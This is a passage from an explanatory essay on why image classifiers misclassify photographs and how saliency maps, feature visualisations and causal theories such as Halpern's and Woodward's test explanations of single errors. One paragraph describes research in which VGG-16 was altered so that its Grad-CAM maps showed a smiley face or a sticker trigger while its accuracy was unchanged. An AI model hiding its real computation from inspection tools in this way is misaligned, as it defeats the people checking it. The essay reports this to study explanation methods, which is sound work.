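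Texture could still be the main cause of errors even if networks usually rely on something else. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) studies ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong with high confidence. It reports that over 90 percent of these photographs contain a texture that does not match the most common one for the correct class, and concludes that texture bias explains the errors.

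To identify the textures, they first ran a network on 362,880 artificial pictures of textures in 56 categories, such as "striped", "fluffy" and "honeycombed", and recorded which object labels it produced for each category. They then gave a photograph the texture label whose record was most similar to the network's output for that photograph.

The problem is that this method identifies the texture from the network's output, then uses the texture to explain that output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "honeycomb" because of something in the background. Its output will resemble its output for honeycombed textures, so the method will probably label the photograph's texture as honeycombed, whatever caused the error. Ten graduate students agreed with the method's texture labels for 61 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among the four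 options. This check did not include the misleading photographs.

The 90 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because about 98 percent of the photographs would fail to match the usual texture for their class if each received one of the 56 textures at random. Up to 60 percent of the photographs had the usual texture of the wrong label and not that of the correct one. This finding is more relevant, but the method would tend to produce it for any confident error. Hoak and colleagues did not alter any of the photographs to see whether the label changed.

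Their conclusion may still be right for many of these errors. It doesn't directly contradict Burgert and colleagues, who mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. A network could classify most of those photographs correctly by using local shape and still make many of its worst errors because of texture.

### From a general tendency to one sofa

Suppose researchers found that surface patterns cause 80 percent (an invented figure) of the errors in which CaffeNet labels furniture as an animal. It would then be reasonable to start out 80 percent confident that the print caused the sofa error. But the other 20 percent of these errors would have another cause, and we could not tell from the general finding whether the sofa error was one of them.

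CaffeNet would also tend to use texture when it classified patterned sofas correctly, so this tendency can't by itself explain why this sofa, unlike those, had a higher logit for "jaguar" than for "studio couch". To explain that, we need to know what the print contributed in this photograph.

Replacing the print with plain fabric, ideally of the same average colour and brightness, would most directly test whether the error depended on the print. If the margin hardly changed, the error did not depend on it, even if CaffeNet goes by texture in most other cases.

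Editing a photograph can introduce new problems, as shuffling the squares did by adding lines between them. Replacing the print with plain fabric would also remove any non-robust features in that part of the picture. Testing a few more versions of the sofa would help distinguish between these possibilities and show what about the print mattered.

| New fabric | What it keeps from the print | What it removes |
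|---|---|---|
| Similar print from another photograph | Rosettes, colours, repetition | The original pixels |
| Stripes in the same colours | Colours, contrast, repetition | Rosettes |
| The same print in greyscale | Rosettes, repetition | Colour |
| One rosette on plain fabric | The form of a rosette | Repetition |

If the plain fabric lowers the margin but the similar print restores it, most of the fall can't be due to the editing or the exact pixels. If stripes keep the margin just as high, "it has spots like a jaguar's" is too specific, because another bold pattern in those colours would have had the same effect. If a single rosette is enough, the pattern didn't have to repeat, and it would be more accurate to say that the network went by a small shape than by texture.

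## Do heat maps and feature pictures show the real cause?

To test an explanation by editing a photograph, a person must already suspect a cause. Researchers have written software that is supposed to find the cause. Some programs produce a saliency map, or heat map, while others draw whatever makes a chosen unit inside the network respond most strongly. A person still has to use these pictures to explain what the network did, and that explanation can be wrong even when the picture is accurate.

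### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the best-known methods. It uses the activations of the last convolutional layer, which still roughly preserve where things are in the picture. In VGG-16, this layer produces 512 maps of 14 by 14 activations. To explain the label "jaguar", the program does the following:

1. It runs the network on the photograph and stores the 512 maps.
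2. For each activation, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the jaguar logit would change if that activation rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
4. At each of the 196 positions, it multiplies every map's activation by that map's weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

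If A1 is the activation of the first map at some position and w1 is that map's weight, then

heat at the position = the larger of 0 and (w1 × A1 + w2 × A2 + … + w512 × A512)

Suppose there were only two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 (invented numbers). On a cushion of the leopard-print sofa, the activations are 4 and 1, so the heat is 1.8 and the cushion looks bright. On the wall, they are 0 and 3. The total is −0.6, which the method sets to zero, so the wall looks the same as a position where both activations were zero, even though it counted against "jaguar".

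The averaging in step 3 also loses information. If a pattern raises the jaguar logit at the top of the picture and lowers it equally at the bottom, its map gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the heat map. And a gradient describes the effect of a slight change, which may differ from the effect of removing the print.

The most serious loss of information comes in step 4, where 512 activations become one number. A cushion could be bright because of a feature map that responds to rosettes, brown cloth, or something people have no name for. The heat map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it computed there. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM easily found the cat, but they could not tell from the coarse heat map why the network had answered "tiger cat" in particular.

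A standard map also covers only one logit. A cushion that raised the logits of "jaguar" and "studio couch" equally would look bright in the jaguar map but contribute nothing to the margin between them. Grad-CAM works for any quantity that has a gradient, so a researcher could apply it to the margin instead.

### A goldfish labelled as a roundworm

*Explaining Failure* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2020) describes an error that heat maps do not explain. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of goldfish "roundworm". The researchers made five kinds of map for it, including Grad-CAM, and none gave a clear reason. The maps showed that the network was using the fish, which it should also use to identify goldfish correctly.

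Hartley and colleagues' own method scores how much each filter in the last convolutional layer matters to the correct class in a misclassified photograph, then compares that score with the filter's scores for the training photographs of that class. A filter is "surprising" if its score is higher than it is for 99.9 percent of those training photographs. In the goldfish photograph, the fish at the bottom strongly activated a surprising filter. The training photographs that activated this filter most strongly showed wheels, and Hartley and colleagues write that the filter "presumably" caused the error.

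When the researchers covered the bottom fish with a plain colour, the network labelled the image correctly. This is good evidence that something about that fish contributed to the error, but not evidence about wheels, because covering the fish removes everything the network might have detected in it. A better test of the wheel filter would be to leave the photograph unchanged, set only that filter's activations to zero and record the margin. Someone would also have to explain why a wheel filter should favour "roundworm". The researchers admit a similar gap in another case, where a filter that responds to jigsaws was surprisingly active for a piece of velvet labelled "swimming trunks".

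Covering part of a picture can also correct a label by luck. Hartley and colleagues tried 44 combinations of region size and number of regions on VGG-16's errors. About 36 percent of the errors disappeared under at least one combination, but no single combination corrected more than about 10 percent. In one combination, they divided each picture into roughly 100 regions and covered 100, leaving almost nothing visible, and 40 labels still became correct. Presumably the network gives even a blank picture some label, and that label happened to be right for those 40. The paper does not compare these results with covering regions at random, so it is hard to know how many of the other corrections reveal a cause.

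Heat maps have particular trouble with errors caused by something missing from the photograph, because they can only highlight what is there. One misclassified photograph showed a gila monster, a kind of lizard, on a red surface. A filter that normally helps the network recognise this class was unusually inactive, and the training photographs that activated it most had light-coloured ground around the animal. When the researchers recoloured the ground white, the network gave the correct label.

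### The print on the toilet seat

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, describe an error much like the one with the sofa. A classifier assigned the label "paintbrush" to a wooden toilet seat with a decorative print. Their method trains a new small network for each photograph to choose which pixels to keep. It favours selections that preserve the label and the activations inside the classifier, and penalises large or scattered ones. For the toilet seat, nearly all the selected pixels were on the print. Suhail and colleagues concluded that the classifier had focused on the print rather than the seat's structure.

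The result shows only that the print was enough to produce the label "paintbrush" when the rest of the picture was gone. It doesn't show that the classifier used that label because painted decorations go with paintbrushes.

The selected region also depends on choices the researchers made. They penalised scattered pixels partly because speckled selections are hard for people to interpret, so the method would tend to miss scattered evidence of the kind Carter and colleagues found. The weight they gave the size penalty ranged from 5.3 to 80 across their photographs and classifiers. Without this penalty, the selection grew to cover a whole object.

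The story about the print needs the same test as the one about the sofa. Someone would have to replace the print with plain wood and see whether the margin became negative. Putting the same print on a tray would then help show whether it has this effect on other objects. The paper reports no such test.

The same appendix shows a stinkhorn mushroom that a classifier labelled "goldfish". The selected pixels covered parts of the background as well as the mushroom, and the researchers wrote only that the model had relied on irrelevant context. The evidence is of the same kind in both cases, but the toilet seat error seems better explained because people can think of a connection between prints and paintbrushes.

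### Huskies, wolves and snow

Nobody knows the true cause of most errors, so there is nothing to check a heat map against. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, avoided this problem by making a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

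The researchers showed ten photographs and the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had labelled eight photographs correctly, but it had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students then saw the same photographs with maps made by LIME, a method from the same paper. LIME divides a picture into regions, hides many combinations of them and fits a weighted sum to the changes in the classifier's output. The map shows the regions with the largest weights.

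Before seeing the maps, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

So a map can lead people to a real fault. But the map alone could not confirm that the students were right. We know they were because of how the researchers had built and tested the classifier. Nearly half the students had thought of snow without any map, and being asked the same questions twice may have prompted others to look harder. "Snow" is also slightly too specific, since other light backgrounds had the same effect.

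*LIMEtree* (2020) points out that LIME can hide a region by filling it with its average colour, but snow filled this way still looks like snow. The output may therefore change very little, and the map can be wrong about how much the snow matters. For this reason, the paper questions the conclusion about snow in the well-known husky photograph. The objection doesn't apply to the classifier's general dependence on light backgrounds, because the evidence for that comes from the 60 photographs.

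Ribeiro and colleagues also used LIME on an error they had not arranged. Google's Inception network gave a photograph of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", so the electric logit was about 0.29 higher than the acoustic one. The map for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, and the researchers thought this made the answer look reasonable. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the fretboard helps to explain the error only if it raised the electric logit more than the acoustic one.

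### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some maps look sensible merely because they resemble the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests to detect this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, a researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and makes a new map after each step. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, the researcher compares the map with one from a network trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels.

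*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. This undermines the proposed answer to the tiger cat question. Selvaraju and colleagues had suggested combining their coarse map with a detailed one from Guided Backpropagation. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the cat's stripes, which they took to be important for "tiger cat". But if the detail in the map hardly depends on the network's weights, the stripes would have appeared whether or not the network used them.

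A heat map can still show the outline of an object after the network's weights have been randomised. One reason is that some methods multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is blank there whatever the network computes, and the digit's outline appears. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows this for a handwritten 3. It also shows a bird that remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, in a map made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The paper's corrected versions of both methods removed much of the leftover outline.

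Not all methods have this problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps did change with random weights for every method it tried that left the gradients unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a newer vision transformer, whose maps also changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would also pass the test by producing new dots for new weights.

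Ordinary Grad-CAM passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. However, in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019), Viering, Wang and colleagues deliberately altered VGG-16 so that its Grad-CAM map was a smiley face for every photograph, while its accuracy stayed at 71.6 percent. Another altered version gave normal maps unless the picture contained a certain sticker, in which case the map pointed to the sticker. Two networks can therefore give practically the same answers and have completely different maps. Viering and colleagues still consider Grad-CAM useful for normally trained networks, but they add that a similar failure could be hard to rule out even there, since it might arise by accident in training.

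### Whether maps help people predict errors

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps make a classifier's answers easier to predict. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a version of VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP maps of those 12.

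People who saw heat maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people who didn't. Across both groups, people were right 79 percent of the time when the network had correctly detected the animal, 47 percent when it had detected an animal that wasn't there, and 37 percent when it had missed one. The study used only a few photographs of each type and was not designed to compare the types, but the pattern fits earlier findings that people expect classifiers to be right.

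The maps also changed what people wrote. Of the features that people with maps mentioned, 84 percent were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 percent for people without maps. For the horse photographs, people with maps mentioned colour and background less often. Blur, contrast and overall colour have no particular location, so a map cannot highlight them, and it may draw attention away from them when they are the cause. The weak results could partly be due to LRP, the method that left a bird visible in a network with randomised layers.

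Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) compared six methods in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study with 1,150 people. Participants saw examples of a classifier's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new pictures without maps. One classifier used the background to distinguish wolves from huskies, as in the 2016 experiment. Another sorted leaves from two plant families. The third, ResNet-50, had misclassified half of the photographs of kit foxes and red foxes used in the study. The table shows the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly after their last round of training.

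| Maps shown in training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps of noisy copies) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion (covers one part at a time) | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Several methods helped a great deal with wolves and huskies, and some helped with leaves. None of the six made a reliable difference for the foxes, the only task about ordinary errors of a good classifier. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because maps show "where" but not "what". When a map highlights the ground around a wolf, people can easily guess that the snow matters. When it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the size, shape or colour of the ears made the difference. The highlighted regions of the two classes were also more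 alike, by a computer measure, in the task where maps failed, which supports this explanation. With only three tasks, other differences between them could also be responsible.

The usual faithfulness score, which applies the erasure test to pixels, did not predict which maps would help people. A map can score well by finding the right pixels, but that is little help to someone who can't tell what those pixels have in common.

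### Pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit in the network detects, which a heat map does not. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to maximise one unit's activation. The resulting picture often contains recognisable features such as eyes or fur. If the picture for a unit that contributed heavily to the sofa's margin were full of rosettes, most people would take this as confirmation that the spots caused the error.

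In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature pictures let people predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy that would activate a unit more. The researchers had placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. People were right 60 percent of the time with no other information and 67 percent of the time with feature pictures. They did just as well with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right 63 percent of the time.

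*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests a reason. The researchers made a feature picture for each class's output unit in an Inception network, then compared the activations these pictures caused in earlier layers with those caused by real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, activations from the feature picture for a class such as "cat" were no more similar to those from photographs of cats than activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The network still gave the feature picture a high final score for "cat", but mostly through different processing from that used for photographs of cats.

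They also proved, more generally, that we can infer very little about the function a neural network unit computes from its highest and lowest points, unless we already know a lot about that function. A feature picture shows only an input that activates the unit most. Suppose two units both reach their maximum of 10 for the same picture of rosettes and their minimum of 0 for the same grey square (the numbers are invented). For the photograph of the sofa, one outputs 8 and the other 1. Their feature pictures are identical, but only the first unit could have contributed much to the error.

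Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature pictures to find ideas but not to confirm them, and always together with real photographs. Real photographs have a similar weakness if we look only at the ones that activate a unit most. The "wheel" filter got its name from such photographs, and we do not know what it responded to in the goldfish.

### Marking what two classes have in common

In *Deliberative Explanations*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2019) came close to automating the shared-feature explanation. Their program finds regions of a picture that support two classes and labels each region with both names. In a photograph of a glaucous gull, it marked the legs and belly with "California gull" and "herring gull". All three species have buff legs and white bellies.

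For each region and pair of classes, the program calculates

score = support for class A × support for class B × contribution to difficulty

where difficulty is an estimate of how hard the picture is to classify. The program marks the regions with high scores.

This formula is poorly suited to explaining why the classifier chose one label over another. In an invented example, a gull's belly adds 3 to the logits of both "herring gull" and "California gull", while its beak adds 2 to the first and nothing to the second. If we leave out difficulty, the belly scores 9 and the beak scores 0. But the belly adds 3 − 3 = 0 to the margin between the two labels, while the beak adds 2. The program would mark the belly and ignore the beak, although only the beak favoured one label over the other. But Wang and Vasconcelos wanted to show what made a decision difficult. They suggest that a doctor could use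 the marked regions to consider a second diagnosis, which seems sensible.

Wang and Vasconcelos evaluated the program mainly against human descriptions. For birds, they counted a part as correct if people had described it similarly in both species. They also showed crowd workers a marked region and photographs of five classes. The workers chose the same two classes as the program for 51.9 percent of the regions, compared with 26.3 percent for random pieces of the same size. They concluded that the network's process correlates well with human reasoning. But in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, agreement with people is evidence of plausibility. Herring gulls and California gulls have similar legs whether or not the network uses them, and the paper doesn't report any test that involved changing the legs and running the network again.

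### Checks that make a map more trustworthy

Researchers have good reasons to keep using maps. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple text classifiers that used at most ten words per document, it found more than 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps look very similar to maps made by covering one part of a picture at a time, which is a real intervention but takes far longer to compute. Maps have also been most useful where the fault had a clear location, as with the snow. In a 2025 example from Suhail and colleagues, the pixels selected for a dog included its leash, which would give a researcher a good reason to test photographs of dogs without leashes.

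A map is more trustworthy if it changes when the classifier's weights change, and if covering the highlighted area lowers the margin more than covering an equally large area elsewhere. Because of the problem with average-coloured snow, the researcher should repeat the covering test with several fillings, such as grey, blur and a patch of another background. The researcher should also write down what the highlighted area is supposed to show and use that interpretation to predict the classifier's answers to new photographs.

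For example, suppose a map of the sofa highlights the cushions. Covering them with grey lowers the margin from 3 to −1, while covering the same amount of wall lowers it only to 2.8 (again, these numbers are invented). Other fillings give similar results. The map has correctly marked a part of the picture that the error depended on. But the cushions have a shape, a colour and a print, and the map would look the same whichever of these the network had used. To find out which it was, the researcher would have to go back to changing the fabric.

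## What must a correct explanation of one error establish?

Changing the fabric on the sofa can still mislead, because several things in a photograph may support the wrong label at once. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about what caused a particular event, which he calls actual causality. "The network goes by texture" is a general claim, whereas an explanation of one misclassified photograph is a claim about actual causality, which has proved surprisingly hard to define.

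Network C, an invented classifier small enough to check by hand, shows the difficulty. It has two labels, "leopard" and "sofa", and three activations just before the output. The table lists each activation for a photograph of a leopard-print sofa on a patterned floor, along with its contribution to the margin of "leopard" over "sofa".

| | Activation | Weight in the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
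| Spots | 2.0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Cushion edges | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Floor pattern | 2.5 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Constant | | | −0.2 |
| Margin | | | 0.7 |

The margin is positive, so C labels the sofa "leopard". If we set the floor activation to zero, the margin falls to −1.3 and the label becomes "sofa". If we set the spots activation to zero instead, the margin falls only to 0.3 and the label stays "leopard". Nearly everyone who looked at the photograph would blame the spots, and the spots did contribute to the error, but removing them doesn't correct it.

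### It explains why the network gave this label and not the correct one

White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* that an explanation of a classifier's output should answer the question "Why E rather than F?" They use a story about Willie Sutton, who was asked by a priest why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. The priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

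An explanation of why CaffeNet labeled the sofa "jaguar" and not "studio couch" may not explain why it chose "jaguar" over "leopard". The presence of spots might explain the first choice, but leopards have spots too, so an explanation of the second would have to mention the size or form of the rosettes.

The explanation also has to cover the weak evidence for the correct label. If C's activation for cushion edges had been 5.0 instead of 3.0, with the same spots and floor, the margin would have been −0.3 and the label correct.

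When the network chooses among 1,000 labels, an intervention that makes the margin negative puts "studio couch" above "jaguar", but a third label may now score higher than both. In that case, the intervention helps to explain why "jaguar" beat "studio couch", although the network still gets the photograph wrong.

### The named factor was present and the network used it

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies Halpern's theory to image classifiers. Its definition first requires that a cause was actually present. For a misclassified picture, that could mean present in the photograph or in the network. Spots that are plainly visible in the photograph may produce no activation for spots in the network, perhaps because the picture is blurred or the spots are unusually large.

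A network can also represent a factor without using it. If C had a fourth activation for the weave of the fabric, with a value of 4.0 and a weight of zero, it would add nothing to the margin. Conversely, an activation for whiskers might have a large weight and help C recognise real leopards, but its value for the sofa would be zero, so it couldn't explain this error.

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2006) distinguishes "how-possibly" explanations, which describe how something could have happened, from "how-actually" explanations, which describe how it did happen. Ptolemy's model traced the planets' paths through the night sky, but it did not explain why they moved as they did. Similarly, the spots could produce the label "jaguar" in some network, and they did in network A, but for network B the same explanation is only how-possibly.

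### Changing the factor changes the output as predicted

The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential theory of causation in which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first through a suitable intervention would change the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the intervention must take complete control of the suspected cause. It must not affect the outcome by any other route or result from something that does. Other causes of the outcome must stay as they were.

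A drug trial without a placebo breaks the rule about other routes, because patients may recover just from being given a treatment. Photo editing can break it too. Suppose someone replaces the leopard print with grey fabric but blurs the cushions in the process, so C's spots activation falls to zero and its cushion-edge activation falls from 3.0 to 2.0. The margin becomes 0 − 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, slightly higher than before, so it would look as if the spots had counted against "leopard".

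Comparing many ordinary photographs is no substitute for an intervention. Suppose people who buy leopard-print sofas also like patterned floors, so that in every available photograph the floor activation is exactly 1.25 times the spots activation. The floor's contribution, 0.8 × floor, is then always equal to 1.0 × spots, and this formula fits every photograph perfectly:

margin = 1.2 × spots − 0.5 × cushion edges − 0.2

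For our sofa it correctly gives a margin of 0.7. But it predicts that removing the spots would lower the margin to −1.7, when the margin would fall only to 0.3. We could reveal this mistake only by changing the spots while leaving the floor alone, not by adding more photographs of the same kind.

The prediction should include the size of the change where possible. In C, removing the spots lowers the margin by 0.4. That is consistent with "the spots contributed", which predicts only that the margin will fall, but not with "the spots caused the error", which predicts a fall of at least 0.7.

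### The account produces the same wrong label

Woodward also requires that the outcome follow from the explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023). We should be able to derive the wrong label from the factors the explanation names and the rule that connects them to the output. For C, the floor pattern, the cushion edges and the constant give a margin of 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so "leopard" follows without mentioning the spots. Adding the spots gives the exact margin of 0.7.

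This requirement matters even when removing the factor corrects the error. In another photograph of the sofa, the cushion edges might be clearer, with an activation of 4.0. The margin would then be 0.4 − 2.0 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the label would still be "leopard". Removing the spots would lower the margin to −0.2 and correct the error. But the spots could not produce the label by themselves, because without the floor the margin would be −1.8. Similarly, in one of Halpern's examples, a forest burns down only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match, so an explanation that mentions only the lightning is incomplete.

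Producing the label is not enough either. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues selected could produce a label when everything else was blank, which left open how much they mattered in the full photograph. Halpern's definition of explanation therefore has one condition about whether the named factors are enough for the outcome and another about whether the outcome depends on them. (Researchers have ways to run both checks inside real networks, although these are harder than in a network with three activations.)

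### It says when the error would happen again

For C, we can state exactly when the label will be "leopard":

0.2 × spots + 0.8 × floor pattern > 0.5 × cushion edges + 0.2

This explanation predicts that the classifier will also label a plain grey sofa "leopard" if the cushions and floor are the same, and that it will label the leopard-print sofa "sofa" on a bare floor. The explanation "It was the spots" gets both predictions wrong. On a bare floor with the same cushions, the spots activation would have to exceed 8.5 to cause the error.

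Woodward calls questions like these "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and he thinks explanations are deeper when they answer more of them. The answers need to hold only within some range. Hooke's law describes how hard a stretched spring pulls back, but it fails once the spring breaks. An explanation of a classifier error might likewise hold for daylight photographs of living rooms and fail for photographs taken at night. That would be acceptable if the explanation included this limit.

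On Woodward's view, an explanation improves when we learn more about what the output depends on, so finding the same error in a hundred nearly identical sofa photographs might not improve it. A grey sofa on the patterned floor would be more informative than another leopard-print sofa there.

Few explanations of real networks will hold without exception, so Chockler and Halpern grade them with two probabilities, alpha and beta. Suppose we put the patterned floor into 100 photographs of sofas and the network labels 70 of them "leopard". The explanation "it was the floor pattern" then has a beta of 0.7. Among cases where the floor and the error occur together, alpha is the proportion in which the floor was at least part of the cause.

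A high beta can be meaningless if the label is common anyway. If nearly every brain scan in the collection is free of tumours, almost any pixel will seem to explain the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern solve this by calculating the probabilities over scans of patients with a suspected tumour. For the sofa, we would use photographs of furniture, which a network should rarely label as a big cat.

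### When either of two causes would have been enough

Network D is the same as C except that the weight for spots is +0.8 and the weight for cushion edges is −0.4. For the same photograph, D's margin is 1.6 − 1.2 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.2.

| What we remove | Margin in C | Margin in D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 (leopard) | 2.2 (leopard) |
| Spots | 0.3 (leopard) | 0.6 (leopard) |
| Floor pattern | −1.3 (sofa) | 0.2 (leopard) |
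| Spots and floor pattern | −1.7 (sofa) | −1.4 (sofa) |

The error in D is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it, so removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who removed the spots, put them back and then removed the floor would see "leopard" both times, and might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both at once changes the label, which shows that this conclusion is wrong.

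Removing only the spots also fails to distinguish the two networks if we look only at the label. Both still output "leopard", although the spots alone could have caused the error in D but not in C. The margins hint at this difference, since removing the spots lowers the margin by 0.4 in C and by 1.6 in D.

Aaron Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that standard interventions on neural networks systematically miss such causes. He is not the Mueller who wrote about cognitive anthropomorphism. His examples come from language models, but White and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They studied networks that detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They used an image-generating program to make a healthy-looking version of each X-ray, then divided the original into segments and replaced up to four at a time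 with the matching segments from the healthy-looking version.

In one X-ray, replacing either of two segments alone left the network's probability of disease unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43 and changed the label to "healthy". Replacing a single segment changed the label for only 17 percent of the X-rays. Another 30 percent needed two segments replaced, 24 percent needed three and 24 percent needed four. For more than four fifths of the X-rays, testing one segment at a time would therefore have found nothing that changed the label.

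Not all of these were overdetermined. Suppose three factors each add 1.5 to a margin and everything else subtracts 2.3. The margin is 2.2, and it stays positive if we remove any one factor, but no factor could produce the error alone because 1.5 − 2.3 is negative. White and colleagues counted an X-ray as overdetermined only if two or more single segments could each raise the healthy version's probability of disease above 0.99. The share that qualified was also 17 percent, by coincidence. In one example, the healthy version scored −4.9 on their formula, where a score of 4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.99. One diseased segment added 11.7, raising the score to 6.8, and another segment could also raise it above 4.6 on its own.

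They point out that LIME cannot represent this, because it describes the probability as a weighted sum. If each of two segments alone raises the probability from about 0 to 0.99, the sum with both present would be about 1.98, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The margin has no upper limit, so a weighted sum does not have this problem there, which is another reason to explain the margin instead of the probability.

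White and colleagues removed misclassified X-rays before the experiment, so their figures cover only correct classifications. Errors may be overdetermined less often, since a network might be wrong by only a small margin, but some networks make errors with high confidence. Checking also takes a lot of computation, because there are 6,195 ways to replace between one and four of 20 segments.

### How definitions of causation deal with this

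Courts often use the "but-for" test, under which something is a cause of an event only if the event would not have happened without it. In D, the error would have happened without the spots and also without the floor pattern, so by this test neither is a cause.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to repair the test. Their original 2001 definition and its 2005 update let us first change other parts of the situation, within certain limits. If we imagine D's sofa on a bare floor, removing the spots takes the margin from 0.2 to −1.4, so the spots are a cause. By the same reasoning, the floor pattern is also a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other things at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, the spots and the floor pattern together are the cause. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this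 sense.

The choice of definition also affects network C. If its floor activation had been 2.0 instead of 2.5, the margin would have been 0.3 with the spots and −0.1 without them. The older definitions allow that hypothetical activation, so they count the spots as a cause of C's error too. Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't count them, because the floor activation was actually 2.5 and changing the floor alone is enough to correct the label. The stricter definition seems more useful for explaining errors, since otherwise almost any small contribution could qualify as a cause in some imagined photograph. But the choice of definition remains unsettled. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an objection in which his theory makes a gang leader, and nobody else, a cause of a victim's death.

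An explanation can name fewer things than the full cause. Chockler and Halpern describe an election with three voters in which a candidate needs only one vote to win. If all three vote for the candidate, any one vote explains the victory, though all three would have to change to reverse it. In their similar example of a cat photograph, either the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws might be enough for the label. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) builds on this idea to find several explanations for one classification.

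"It was the spots" is therefore an acceptable explanation of D's error if it means that the spots were enough, given the cushions, but false if it means that D would have been right about a plain sofa. People who give shared-feature explanations rarely say which they mean, and most listeners probably assume the second. It is clearer to say that either the spots or the floor pattern would have been enough.

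Only the label is overdetermined in D. The spots and the floor pattern each pass the ordinary but-for test as causes of the margin being as high as 2.2, because removing either one lowers it. Halpern makes a similar point about a forest fire that either the lightning or the match alone would have started, but that burned more fiercely because of both.

### Backup causes and broken chains

Sometimes one cause prevents another from taking effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though it fails the but-for test.

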